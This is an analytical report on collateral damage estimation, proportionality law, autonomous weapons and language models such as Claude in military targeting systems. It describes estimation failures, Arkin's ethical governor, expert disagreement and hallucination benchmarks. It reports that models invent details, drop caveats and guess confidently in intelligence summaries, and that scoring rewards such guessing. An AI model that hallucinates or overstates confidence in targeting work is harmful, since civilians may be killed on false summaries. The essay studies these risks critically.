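The bomb, the fuse and the walls are identical in all four rows. An analyst who knows that the building is a school would probably recommend a night attack, for which the manual's standard phrase is "Night attack only". If displaced families are sleeping in the classrooms, that precaution leads to the highest toll in the table.

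### Errors that better weapon modelling cannot fix

Expected casualties are the number of people present multiplied by each person's chance of serious harm, so a mistake about what a building is can make the estimate far too low. If planners think a building holds 10 people, each with a 0.5 chance of serious harm, the expected number of casualties is 5. If it is actually a school holding 150 people with the same chance of harm, the expected number is 75.

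Better weapon modelling would not have revealed this error. If a building is assumed to hold 10 people, the estimate cannot exceed 10, even if the bomb is certain to hurt everyone inside. Changing the chance of harm from 0.5 to 0.4 would only lower the estimate from 5 to 4, when the true figure was 60 or more.

An average can also hide a small chance of a disaster. If a building has a 90% chance of being empty and a 10% chance of being a school with 150 people inside, and a strike would injure or kill half the people there, the expected number of casualties is 0.1 × 150 × 0.5 = 7.5, but the strike will hurt either nobody or about 75 people. Analysts must tell the commander about their assumptions and uncertainties, but the worksheet has no column for them.

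Misidentifying the target is a worse problem, because the estimate depends on correct identification. The worksheet counts people in neighbouring buildings and in dual-use targets, but not the occupants of a building that analysts believe is purely military. If families live there, the estimate omits them. According to a footnote by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, operational experience indicates that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification".

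### What the procedure leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge other limits. They warn commanders never to treat a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count, because no method can predict exactly where civilians will be. The procedure leaves out people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not account for secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition or fuel stored at the target, and its tables may understate the danger on flat, open ground. It also does not require an estimate for tank guns, aircraft cannon or small rockets.

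Troops under attack can also use force in self-defence without working through the levels. When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a quick "field" estimate, which the manual describes as a degraded form of the analysis.

A US strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved several of these gaps. An aircraft dropped a guided bomb on two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. According to Defense Daily's account of the Pentagon investigation, the bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives the group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A more accurate model of the bomb's effects would have helped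 little without information about the people and the explosives.

### The casualty threshold

Until 2018, US forces compared the estimate with a fixed limit, the noncombatant casualty cutoff value. If the limit was 10, a strike with an estimate of 10 or lower counted as "low" and did not need special approval on this ground. An estimate of 11 made it "high", and the decision went to the defense secretary or the president unless they had delegated it. In the invented case, the school's daytime estimate of 19 would have exceeded the limit, but planners could have stayed under it by attacking only at night.

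The practice of setting a limit on expected civilian casualties grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, according to Peter Gersten, who ran the Predator drone cell that day. He told Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Commanders wanted a number agreed in advance so they could settle such arguments quickly. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency.

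Gersten later helped run the air campaign against Islamic State. He said that when he asked for permission to exceed the limit, General Lloyd Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". On this account, officers had to seek permission to exceed the limit, but it rarely stopped them from going ahead with a strike.

The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had been neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed, saying that lower limits had led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible but hard to establish, because US forces relaxed their rules at the end of 2016, during the battle for the crowded city of Mosul, and either the looser rules or the urban fighting could have increased deaths.

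David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. With or without a limit, the commander still has to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive, which is a separate question from how large it will be.

### How estimates compare with outcomes

A threshold's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimate that planners compare with it, and US forces seem to have done little to check that accuracy. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on civilian casualties he had not seen the department reconcile its predictions with actual deaths. A Pentagon spokesman replied that so many factors affect civilian casualties that it was "generally not practical" to isolate the effect of one estimation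 tool. Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA, strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were feasible, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differed.

Poor records are part of the problem. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation review that Lewis co-wrote, found that air campaigns are inherently bad at detecting civilian harm and that military intelligence concentrates on the enemy. McNerney called the department's data management "a hot mess" of spreadsheets on scattered drives, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022).

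Outside sources such as charities and journalists alerted the Pentagon to 58% of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017. If analysts had checked their predictions only against the casualties the military itself noticed, the predictions would have looked much more accurate than they were.

The most detailed evidence comes from the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, examined 1,311 of these assessments, covering strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to early 2018. The military judged 216 of the reports credible. Times reporters also visited the sites of 60 of the credible cases and about three dozen others, and found hundreds of deaths missing from the official count.

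Many of the errors were about who was present. Analysts reported no civilians when families were sleeping through the day during Ramadan, sheltering from the summer heat or gathering in one house for safety. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, planners relied on flawed theories of civilians' "patterns of life". Some strikes followed only seconds of video, and cameras could not see through roofs. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area when the weapon was already on its way and were killed. The estimation procedure leaves out such passers-by.

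The deadliest errors came from misidentifying the target. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where villagers were sheltering, and more than 120 people died. Under the worksheet's logic, nobody in those houses would have counted as a civilian.

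The files show how estimates fail but not how often, because they cover only strikes that someone reported for harming civilians. Thousands of other strikes may have gone as predicted or killed people whose deaths nobody reported. Inaccurate bombing was seldom the cause of the failures. Khan writes that the bombs hit their targets with "near-unerring accuracy".

A second RAND review, of the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, similarly found that conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence were the major causes of civilian casualties, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). In the review, RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war.

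### The steps that AI can speed up

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the manual, already listed two approved tools for automated estimation. Later software called DCiDE automated more of the procedure and became part of its successor, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. Such tools can follow the manual's fixed rules without machine learning. AI could also supply the inputs to those rules.

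The most valuable input would be a better count of the people present. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Garlasco's team used old census figures. He has since worked with a US university on using combined mobile phone data to show when people are in an area. This data can reveal a crowd that a census would miss, but the number of active phones may not match the number of people. Small children have no phones, and several adults may share one. Batteries also die when the power fails, so the data would be weakest in the places under heaviest attack. If software learns in peacetime that ten active phones usually mean 15 people, it may badly undercount a basement full of families whose phones are off.

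In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, how software estimated the number of people in a house during the war in Gaza. It estimated how many had lived there before the war, then reduced that figure by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with 10 residents counted as 5. The officers said that, to save time, the army did not check the estimates by watching the houses. Their account gives no error rate, but the calculation can be wrong for individual houses because families leave or stay together, and those who stay may take in relatives. An average of 5 people per house could mean one empty house and one with 10 people, or three empty houses and one with 20.

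AI can also label buildings from images. A recogniser could compare the no-strike list with new pictures every day and flag a playground that has appeared beside a building labelled a warehouse. But image recognition is less reliable when images differ from its training data, and a school that meets in a former factory may look like a factory. If analysts let the software remove protected labels as well as add them, one wrong label could reduce an estimate of civilian harm from 19 to 1.

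Damage modelling is a more promising use, because engineers can compare predictions with weapons tests. A model trained on many detailed simulations could predict in seconds how a particular building would respond to a blast. Its errors would come mainly from unknown materials, earlier damage and flying debris. The Joint Chiefs acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had properly measured the hazard from blast debris, although operations had shown it was significant.

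Software can also try hundreds of combinations of weapon, fuse, aim point and hour, and propose the one with the lowest estimate. This may spare civilians whom a hurried planner would have put at risk, but the winning estimate is likely to be too low. Every estimate contains some error, and picking the lowest of several hundred favors those that understate the danger. In the invented case, the program would propose bombing the school at night, because the table's assumed occupancy at that hour is zero. Planners need to check the proposed option against information that the program did not use to select it.

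### Consistency, speed and feedback

Defenders of automation reply, with good reason, that the existing human procedure is flawed too. Tired analysts make arithmetic mistakes, interpret rules differently and use out-of-date tables. Software applies the same rule every time. It can also repeat the calculation until the weapon is released, which matters because collateral damage estimates "are perishable", as the manual puts it. If phones or cameras show people arriving at a building, an automated system could warn the crew while there is still time to abort. Many of the failures in the Times files involved this kind of late change.

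Applying the same rule to every strike helps most when the rule is right. If a hundred analysts independently estimate how many people are in a hundred houses, some will guess too high and others too low. If one program halves every count, it understates the danger in all hundred strikes, and no one using a different method is there to catch the error. A consistent error is easier to correct, though, once someone has measured it. Defense Daily also quotes the argument that recalibrating the US model could remove false concerns about civilians in some cases and correct underestimates in others.

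Such corrections depend on records of what happened. Engineers cannot tune a program to predict deaths that nobody counted, and training it on the military's incomplete casualty records would make it underestimate civilian casualties. Garlasco said that US forces had stopped their ground investigations in 2015, and Khan found that officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the cases she examined.

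Operators also need to know when to distrust the software. In the Joint Targeting School's five-day course, students work through the estimates themselves and must score at least 80% on two exams, which should help them spot an absurd result. The lesson on automated estimation lasts one hour, comes after the exams and is not tested.

Armed forces may also respond to better estimates by making more attacks. Lewis told the Times that US forces had used precise missiles less to lower the risk to civilians than to "make attacks that maybe we couldn't do before". If software cuts an hour's analysis to a minute, a commander can use the time saved to check who is in the building or to approve more strikes.

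## Can a machine judge whether civilian harm is proportionate?

Once planners have estimated the civilian harm, the commander has to weigh it against what the attack would achieve. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

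A widely used test for applying those words comes from *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the case against the man who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) considered whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges found one shelling disproportionate although half of its victims were soldiers.

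According to the London research institute Chatham House (2018), the attacker first identifies the harm the attack would foreseeably cause, then gives it a weight and balances it against the weight of the expected military advantage. The harm includes disease and, in principle, mental injury, which is difficult to measure. Chatham House calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard", so some attacks clearly breach it even though nobody can draw an exact line.

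### Why the comparison is hard to program

Software can help estimate civilian casualties, but weighing them against the military advantage is harder. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a radar beside a house where four people live, so that its aircraft can cross the border safely for a week. No unit measures both four lives and a week of safer flights. Planners could estimate how many aircrew would die if the radar were left in place, but the law does not specify how many enemy civilians a commander may kill to save one pilot.

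Programs often weigh different kinds of things against each other. A navigation app can weigh minutes against tolls once somebody has set a monetary value for a minute. A weapon could weigh civilian lives against radars in the same way if somebody specified how many lives destroying a radar was worth.

The value of a target also depends on the attacker's plan, which keeps changing. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal on Monday, when enemy reserves have to cross it, but by Tuesday the attacker's own troops may need it intact. A camera couldn't detect this change because the bridge would look the same. A weapon would need current information from headquarters, and enemy jamming may block it.

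Whether an attack is proportionate can change after launch. If a family stops beside the target, an autonomous weapon that is out of contact would have to notice them and again weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

### The case for human judgement

Human Rights Watch has argued since 2012 that proportionality involves more than balancing quantities, and that programmers cannot prepare a weapon for every situation in which it might have to apply the test. The second part of this argument is weaker now that a language model can read a battle plan it has never seen and write a reasoned assessment of an attack, without a separate rule for each situation. This ability does not establish that the assessment is sound enough to act on.

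The ICRC holds that people must reach the legal conclusion themselves, however capable the software is. A 2026 post on its law and policy blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that advice from a machine can also weaken human judgement. A commander who first sees an estimate of five deaths may stay close to five even when new information points to fifty, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Officers who routinely follow recommendations may also lose the skill of judging for themselves. Dorsey accepts that such systems can help protect civilians, but warns that they encourage commanders to treat a legal and moral judgement as arithmetic. However, she draws too sharp a contrast between people and machines when she writes that algorithmic processing leaves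 no room for uncertainty, since many models express their estimates as probabilities.

In the Anthropic case, Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars, gave a US appeals court a stricter version of the argument. They wrote that the Catholic doctrine of just war requires a human being to make "a particular judgment" about whether the force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal. Such judgements are "prudential—not mere pattern matching", meaning they require practical wisdom about the case at hand. The scholars concluded that lethal autonomous weapons could never meet the conditions for fighting justly. They agreed with Anthropic that current models are too unreliable, but their conclusion would apply even to a perfectly reliable model.

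Much then depends on how specific the judgement has to be. A commander who orders an artillery barrage judges its effect on an area without seeing each person there. If that is specific enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small, well-observed area for ten minutes might also meet the requirement. The scholars could reply that gunners choose where each shell should land, while an autonomous weapon selects where and when to attack after the commander has made the decision. That difference is slight for a ten-minute flight over a known artillery position but large for a long search over a town.

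### A judgement made before launch

Two scholars of the laws of war, Michael Schmitt and Marco Sassòli, argue that autonomous weapons can comply with the proportionality rule if the commander makes the value judgement before launch and sets suitable limits. The commander might permit attacks on rocket launchers but not on lorries, exclude a town centre, and set a maximum number of expected civilian casualties for each kind of target. Schmitt thought it unlikely that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage case by case, so his argument relies on people to make that assessment and set cautious limits. Sassòli adds that the weapon would need constant updates about military plans and operations.

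This reply shows that a weapon can operate lawfully without understanding proportionality. It also makes the commander's task harder, because one decision has to cover every attack the settings allow.

In a hypothetical case, a launcher could be in any of ten places. An attack would hurt nobody at nine of them and 40 people at the tenth, which is beside a clinic, for an average of 4. A commander who considers 5 casualties acceptable for a launcher might approve the mission based on that average, even though an attack beside the clinic would cause eight times the acceptable harm. To judge proportionality properly, the commander has to find the clinic before launch and exclude that location, or give the weapon a reliable way to recognise the clinic and hold fire.

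The larger the area and the longer the flight, the more such cases the commander has to foresee. Over a city, this may take so much information that the commander might almost as well approve each attack separately.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building the limits into the machine. His argument that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers rests partly on this design. According to Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), he first described every action a robot could use to kill, then wrote constraints based on the Geneva Conventions.

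The weapon's planning software proposes an attack, and a separate program, the ethical governor, checks it. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, define a set of ethically permissible lethal responses. If ρ is the proposed attack and E is that set, the governor's rule amounts to

output = ρ if ρ is in E, and no attack otherwise.

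When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another option, and tells the operator which constraint the attack might have breached. It would also send a message to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He told Hyman, a technology journalist, that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the governor.

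The governor is a filter and chooses no targets of its own. A fault in it can block a lawful attack or let an unlawful one through. Whether it protects civilians depends on how its designers define E. For proportionality, the simplest possible constraint would be

allow the attack only if H ≤ k × V,

where H is the expected number of civilian casualties, V is the target's military value, and k is the number of casualties permitted per unit of value. If a commander gives a rocket launcher a value of 10 and k is 0.3, the limit is 3. The governor would allow an attack with an estimate of 2 and block one with an estimate of 5.

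The check is easy to compute, but every number in it can be wrong. If the launcher has fired its last rocket, V should fall, but the weapon may keep using 10. If the supposed warehouse next door is a school, H may be 19 when the program puts it at 1. There is also no established value for k. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* quotes Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who studies public policy at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, as saying of this coefficient that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

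Designers could avoid the argument over k by setting it to zero, so that the weapon never fires when it predicts civilian harm. An enemy could then protect a launcher by parking it beside a house, and the weapon would not carry out some attacks that the law allows. But it would no longer have to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and the remaining difficulty would be the technical one of detecting whether civilians are there. The case for delegation is therefore strongest where the situation allows the commander to be very cautious.

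A limit on each attack does not cap the total. If a commander launches 20 drones, each limited to 3 expected civilian casualties, the settings permit up to 60. The commander also has to judge whether that total is proportionate, and no single drone's governor would calculate it.

### What happened when experts judged the same attacks

Both sides of this debate tend to assume that competent people can tell which attacks are proportionate. *Unreliable protection*, a 2020 paper by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues in the European Journal of International Law, tested this assumption with 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the US public.

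Each participant read about two possible attacks by a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. One target was the enemy's main headquarters, and its loss would seriously weaken the enemy's ability to direct the war. The other was a fairly small airbase, one of three. Both stood near densely populated areas, and the chance to strike would probably be gone the next day. In both scenarios, there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so participants had only proportionality to consider.

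Participants who accepted a target as legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths they named. They could also decline to answer. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, report the numbers that participants named.

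| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Airbase: median limit | Airbase: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| US public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

A strike on the headquarters that was likely to kill 200 civilians would have exceeded the median academic's limit, but at least a quarter of the academics who named a number would have allowed 500 deaths or more. These ranges leave out the most extreme answers, including a few so high that they raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448.

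The experts did better in other respects. They chose the two extreme replies less often than the public did, and on average they permitted more deaths for the more valuable target, as the proportionality rule implies. Officers with and without combat experience gave similar answers, but American academics and officers set higher limits than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves.

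Some participants also read that the army expected about 30 civilian deaths, which tested the anchoring effect that worries Dorsey. Statman and colleagues report that the figure influenced the academics and the public, although the effect in their statistical model is too uncertain to be strong evidence. They found no such influence on officers. A short questionnaire poorly reproduces the conditions of a command post, but the result gives little support to the idea that a machine's estimate will inevitably determine a commander's judgement.

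The headquarters figures come from only 66 of the academics and 99 of the officers, because the others did not name a number. None of the respondents had the staff, maps and intelligence that a real commander would have. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli jurist commenting in the same publication, gives three likely causes of the disagreement: the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions, and different estimates of how much the attack would achieve. Better information might bring those estimates closer together. Kremnitzer also suggests expressing military advantage in lives saved where possible, and asking what toll among one's own civilians would seem acceptable if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage.

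An earlier experiment suggests that political views influence even lawyers' judgements of proportionality. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* describes how 331 practising lawyers and legal academics judged plans for targeted killings. The experts were more likely to approve a plan when its goal was more important and less likely when it would infringe rights more severely. But "hawks" had a 90.9% probability of judging a plan proportionate, compared with 52.1% for "doves".

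These findings complicate the case for having a person make every decision. Human judgement may be morally necessary, but how well it protects civilians depends on who is in command. A machine would at least apply one standard, which lawyers could inspect and dispute before a war.

The findings also show a problem with programming the rule. Engineers setting the governor's limit for the headquarters could take 50 from the officers or 125 from the academics, but either choice would build one side of an unresolved dispute into the system. Testing would be difficult too. Engineers can check whether a recogniser has found a tank because people can establish whether one is there. Proportionality has no comparable set of correct answers, so a model trained on experts' verdicts could learn only to imitate a group that disagrees.

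However, Statman and colleagues found broad agreement among experts that attacks are permissible when the civilian harm is very small compared with their military value, and forbidden when it is far too large. A weapon limited to attacks with a negligible risk to civilians would avoid the disputed cases in between. For those cases, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan suggest that armies might refrain from attacking when in doubt, except perhaps in a war for national survival.

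Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also responds to the study, argues that the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards. Software can help with much of this. But Cohen also thinks the decision should rest with the military authority that knows most about the attack's effects on civilians. A commander who has lost contact with a weapon may no longer be that authority.

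### Who answers for an attack that nobody saw

The case for deciding before launch relies on holding the commander responsible afterwards. The Catholic scholars fear that autonomous weapons will instead shift responsibility from people to machines. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, illustrates the problem with a Russian attack in Ukraine in July 2026. He writes that the operators, who had programmed an experimental drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, "selected a target category, not a victim". The drone flew without any link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three.

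A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use. The accountability gap concerns individuals, whom a court can punish only if prosecutors prove a guilty state of mind. To convict a commander of a disproportionate attack, prosecutors in the Galić case had to show that he launched it wilfully and knew of circumstances that gave reason to expect excessive civilian casualties. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, in which a person accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it, but not mere negligence.

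A commander who cannot watch the weapon does not automatically have a defence. A commander who knows that a drone cannot detect civilians, and sends it to search a crowded town anyway, accepts the possibility that it will kill them. It would be much harder to convict a commander who relied on test results that later proved misleading. If the testers were careless and the designers too optimistic, people may die through a series of mistakes, none of which is a war crime.

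The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness alone may not be enough for a conviction there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact.

Pilots have bombed families because of honest but mistaken human reports, so killing through negligence, or without anyone being to blame, is not new in war. But it is harder to establish what happened when no one observes the weapon's attack. After an ordinary strike, investigators can question the crew and the analysts. If a one-way drone attacks while its communications are jammed, investigators may have only the wreckage, which may not show what the sensors detected or why the software chose that target.

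Arkin's early design, summarised in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), included a mechanism to advise operators that they were ultimately responsible for deploying the robot. Operators who had been warned would find it harder to claim they didn't know the risks, but they still wouldn't know what the robot would encounter. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

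The duty to verify targets before an attack is another way to hold commanders to account. Sending a weapon into a populated area when neither its software nor any person can verify its targets may itself breach the law, whatever the weapon hits.

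## What can go wrong when language models handle target intelligence?

Analysts check a target mostly by reading files, and language models can now do much of this reading for them. A commander who has no time to read the files may see only the model's summary.

### What language models do in targeting software

There is good evidence that language models summarise reports and combine material from several sources. The most detailed public account, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. One Maven tool lets users upload documents for a language model to analyse, and another provides assistants that use an organisation's own data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can also find patterns across thousands of detections from image recognisers and help analysts interpret an enemy's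 intentions. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven.

It is less clear whether language models choose or rank targets. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven, which includes Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) notes that two unnamed sources confirmed Claude's use against Iran and that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was used. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) says commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them, and produce new lists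 after reading damage reports.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives a different account of Claude's part in this. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that coordinates Maven's other programs and does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be true. Maven had programs for detecting and matching targets before it had a language model, so the system as a whole may rank targets even if Claude only passes on the user's request and describes the result.

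The Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) states that the US targeting system reportedly writes its own legal justification for each strike it recommends. This is an allegation, and the brief's source for it is a Guardian article, not a military document. The brief also quotes a declaration from Anthropic's court papers that Claude Gov, the version of Claude for government, can "identify threats" in satellite images and intercepts within seconds. The declaration describes what the product can do, but does not show that anyone used it this way in Iran.

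SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CSIS. Changing suppliers would not remove the problem, because every company's language models hallucinate.

### Four errors in one summary

Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise the evidence about a garage. The files contain an intercepted call in which a man known as Abu Samir asks for rockets, a record showing that a mechanic called Samir Nasser rents the garage, and an informant's note that fighters "may have" kept weapons there last spring.

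The model might invent a detail, such as drone footage of men unloading crates at the garage. It might write that fighters keep weapons there, leaving out the informant's doubt and the date. It might treat Abu Samir and Samir Nasser as one man because their names are similar, and so wrongly identify a mechanic as an arms buyer. Or it might call the evidence "high confidence" when the files justify only suspicion.

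Some of these errors are harder to spot than others. An analyst who looks for the drone footage will find that it does not exist. The dropped caveat is harder to notice because the rest of the sentence matches a real report. The wrong merger may be harder still, since the call and the rental record are both accurate and only the link between them is wrong.

An image recogniser fails differently from a language model because it mislabels something in a picture, and an analyst can look at that picture again. If a summary includes the label without its confidence score, it drops another caveat, and readers can't see how uncertain the label was.

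A summary can also accurately reflect its sources and still be false. The Tech Justice Law Project's brief points out that a model may accurately summarise outdated data without identifying it as unreliable. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, a model that repeats the entry has not hallucinated, and a test that only compares summaries with their sources would mark the summary as correct.

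### Why language models make things up

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. It learns grammar easily because grammar follows patterns, but nothing in a person's name reveals their birthday. Even if the date was missing from its training data, the model can still produce one that looks right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

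Their explanation starts from an easier task. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of plausible false ones, in which the model only has to sort one from the other. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

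where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. A model that would sort 10% of such statements wrongly should therefore produce false ones at least about 20% of the time.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the proof shows that the share of false answers after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

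Target intelligence is full of one-off facts, such as who uses a particular phone or rents a particular garage. However, the rule about such facts applies to a model that answers from memory, and targeting software often supplies the relevant documents with the question. The rule does not explain why a model misreads a report it has been given. Kalai and colleagues name other causes that could lead to such errors, including models that are poor at a task and prompts unlike anything in the training data.

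Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Later stages of training could train a language model to say "I don't know" more often, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used this kind of scoring.

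*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models on a factual test called SimpleQA. One, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

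A targeting summary needs the opposite incentive, because a blank costs an analyst some time and a wrong guess may kill someone. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, each wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a guess that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

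The Nature paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, so the warning had some effect. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

### How often they are wrong

Measured hallucination rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the question and what the testers count. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. When it came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

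Models have improved since. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a late 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% of questions wrong. On the remaining 9%, it declines to answer or is only partly right.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct. For Fable 5.2, that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%. A model with a low rate seldom gives a wrong answer when it can't produce the right one, which is valuable in intelligence work, but it may not be able to answer many questions correctly.

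These questions test memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to an analyst's work by requiring models to cite a source for each factual claim over three rounds of questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 60.0% of the time without web search and 30.2% with it. The figures for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 were 53.8% and 38.2%.

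Fan and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by including many questions about obscure details. They note that GPT-5 models had a rate of only about 1% on an older test about well-documented subjects. Newer models also tend to do better, as GPT-5.2 did compared with GPT-5. In a separate experiment, models declined to answer more often when asked about artworks and papers that did not exist than when asked about real but little-known ones. A minor commander or a small village is likely to be real but little known, and models are more inclined to guess about such subjects.

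*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper on summarising, reports that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the source, even when given the text to summarise. Vectara, the company behind a well-known test for such errors, has since introduced a larger and harder one to challenge the best models.

Tests on military material so far reveal little about errors in target summaries. *SALUTE* (2026) tests language models on defence questions, some of which a model generated from news articles. Its instructions for producing the answers give the main source priority when sources conflict. That is sensible for an exam, but a commander needs to know if two intelligence reports disagree about who lives in a house.

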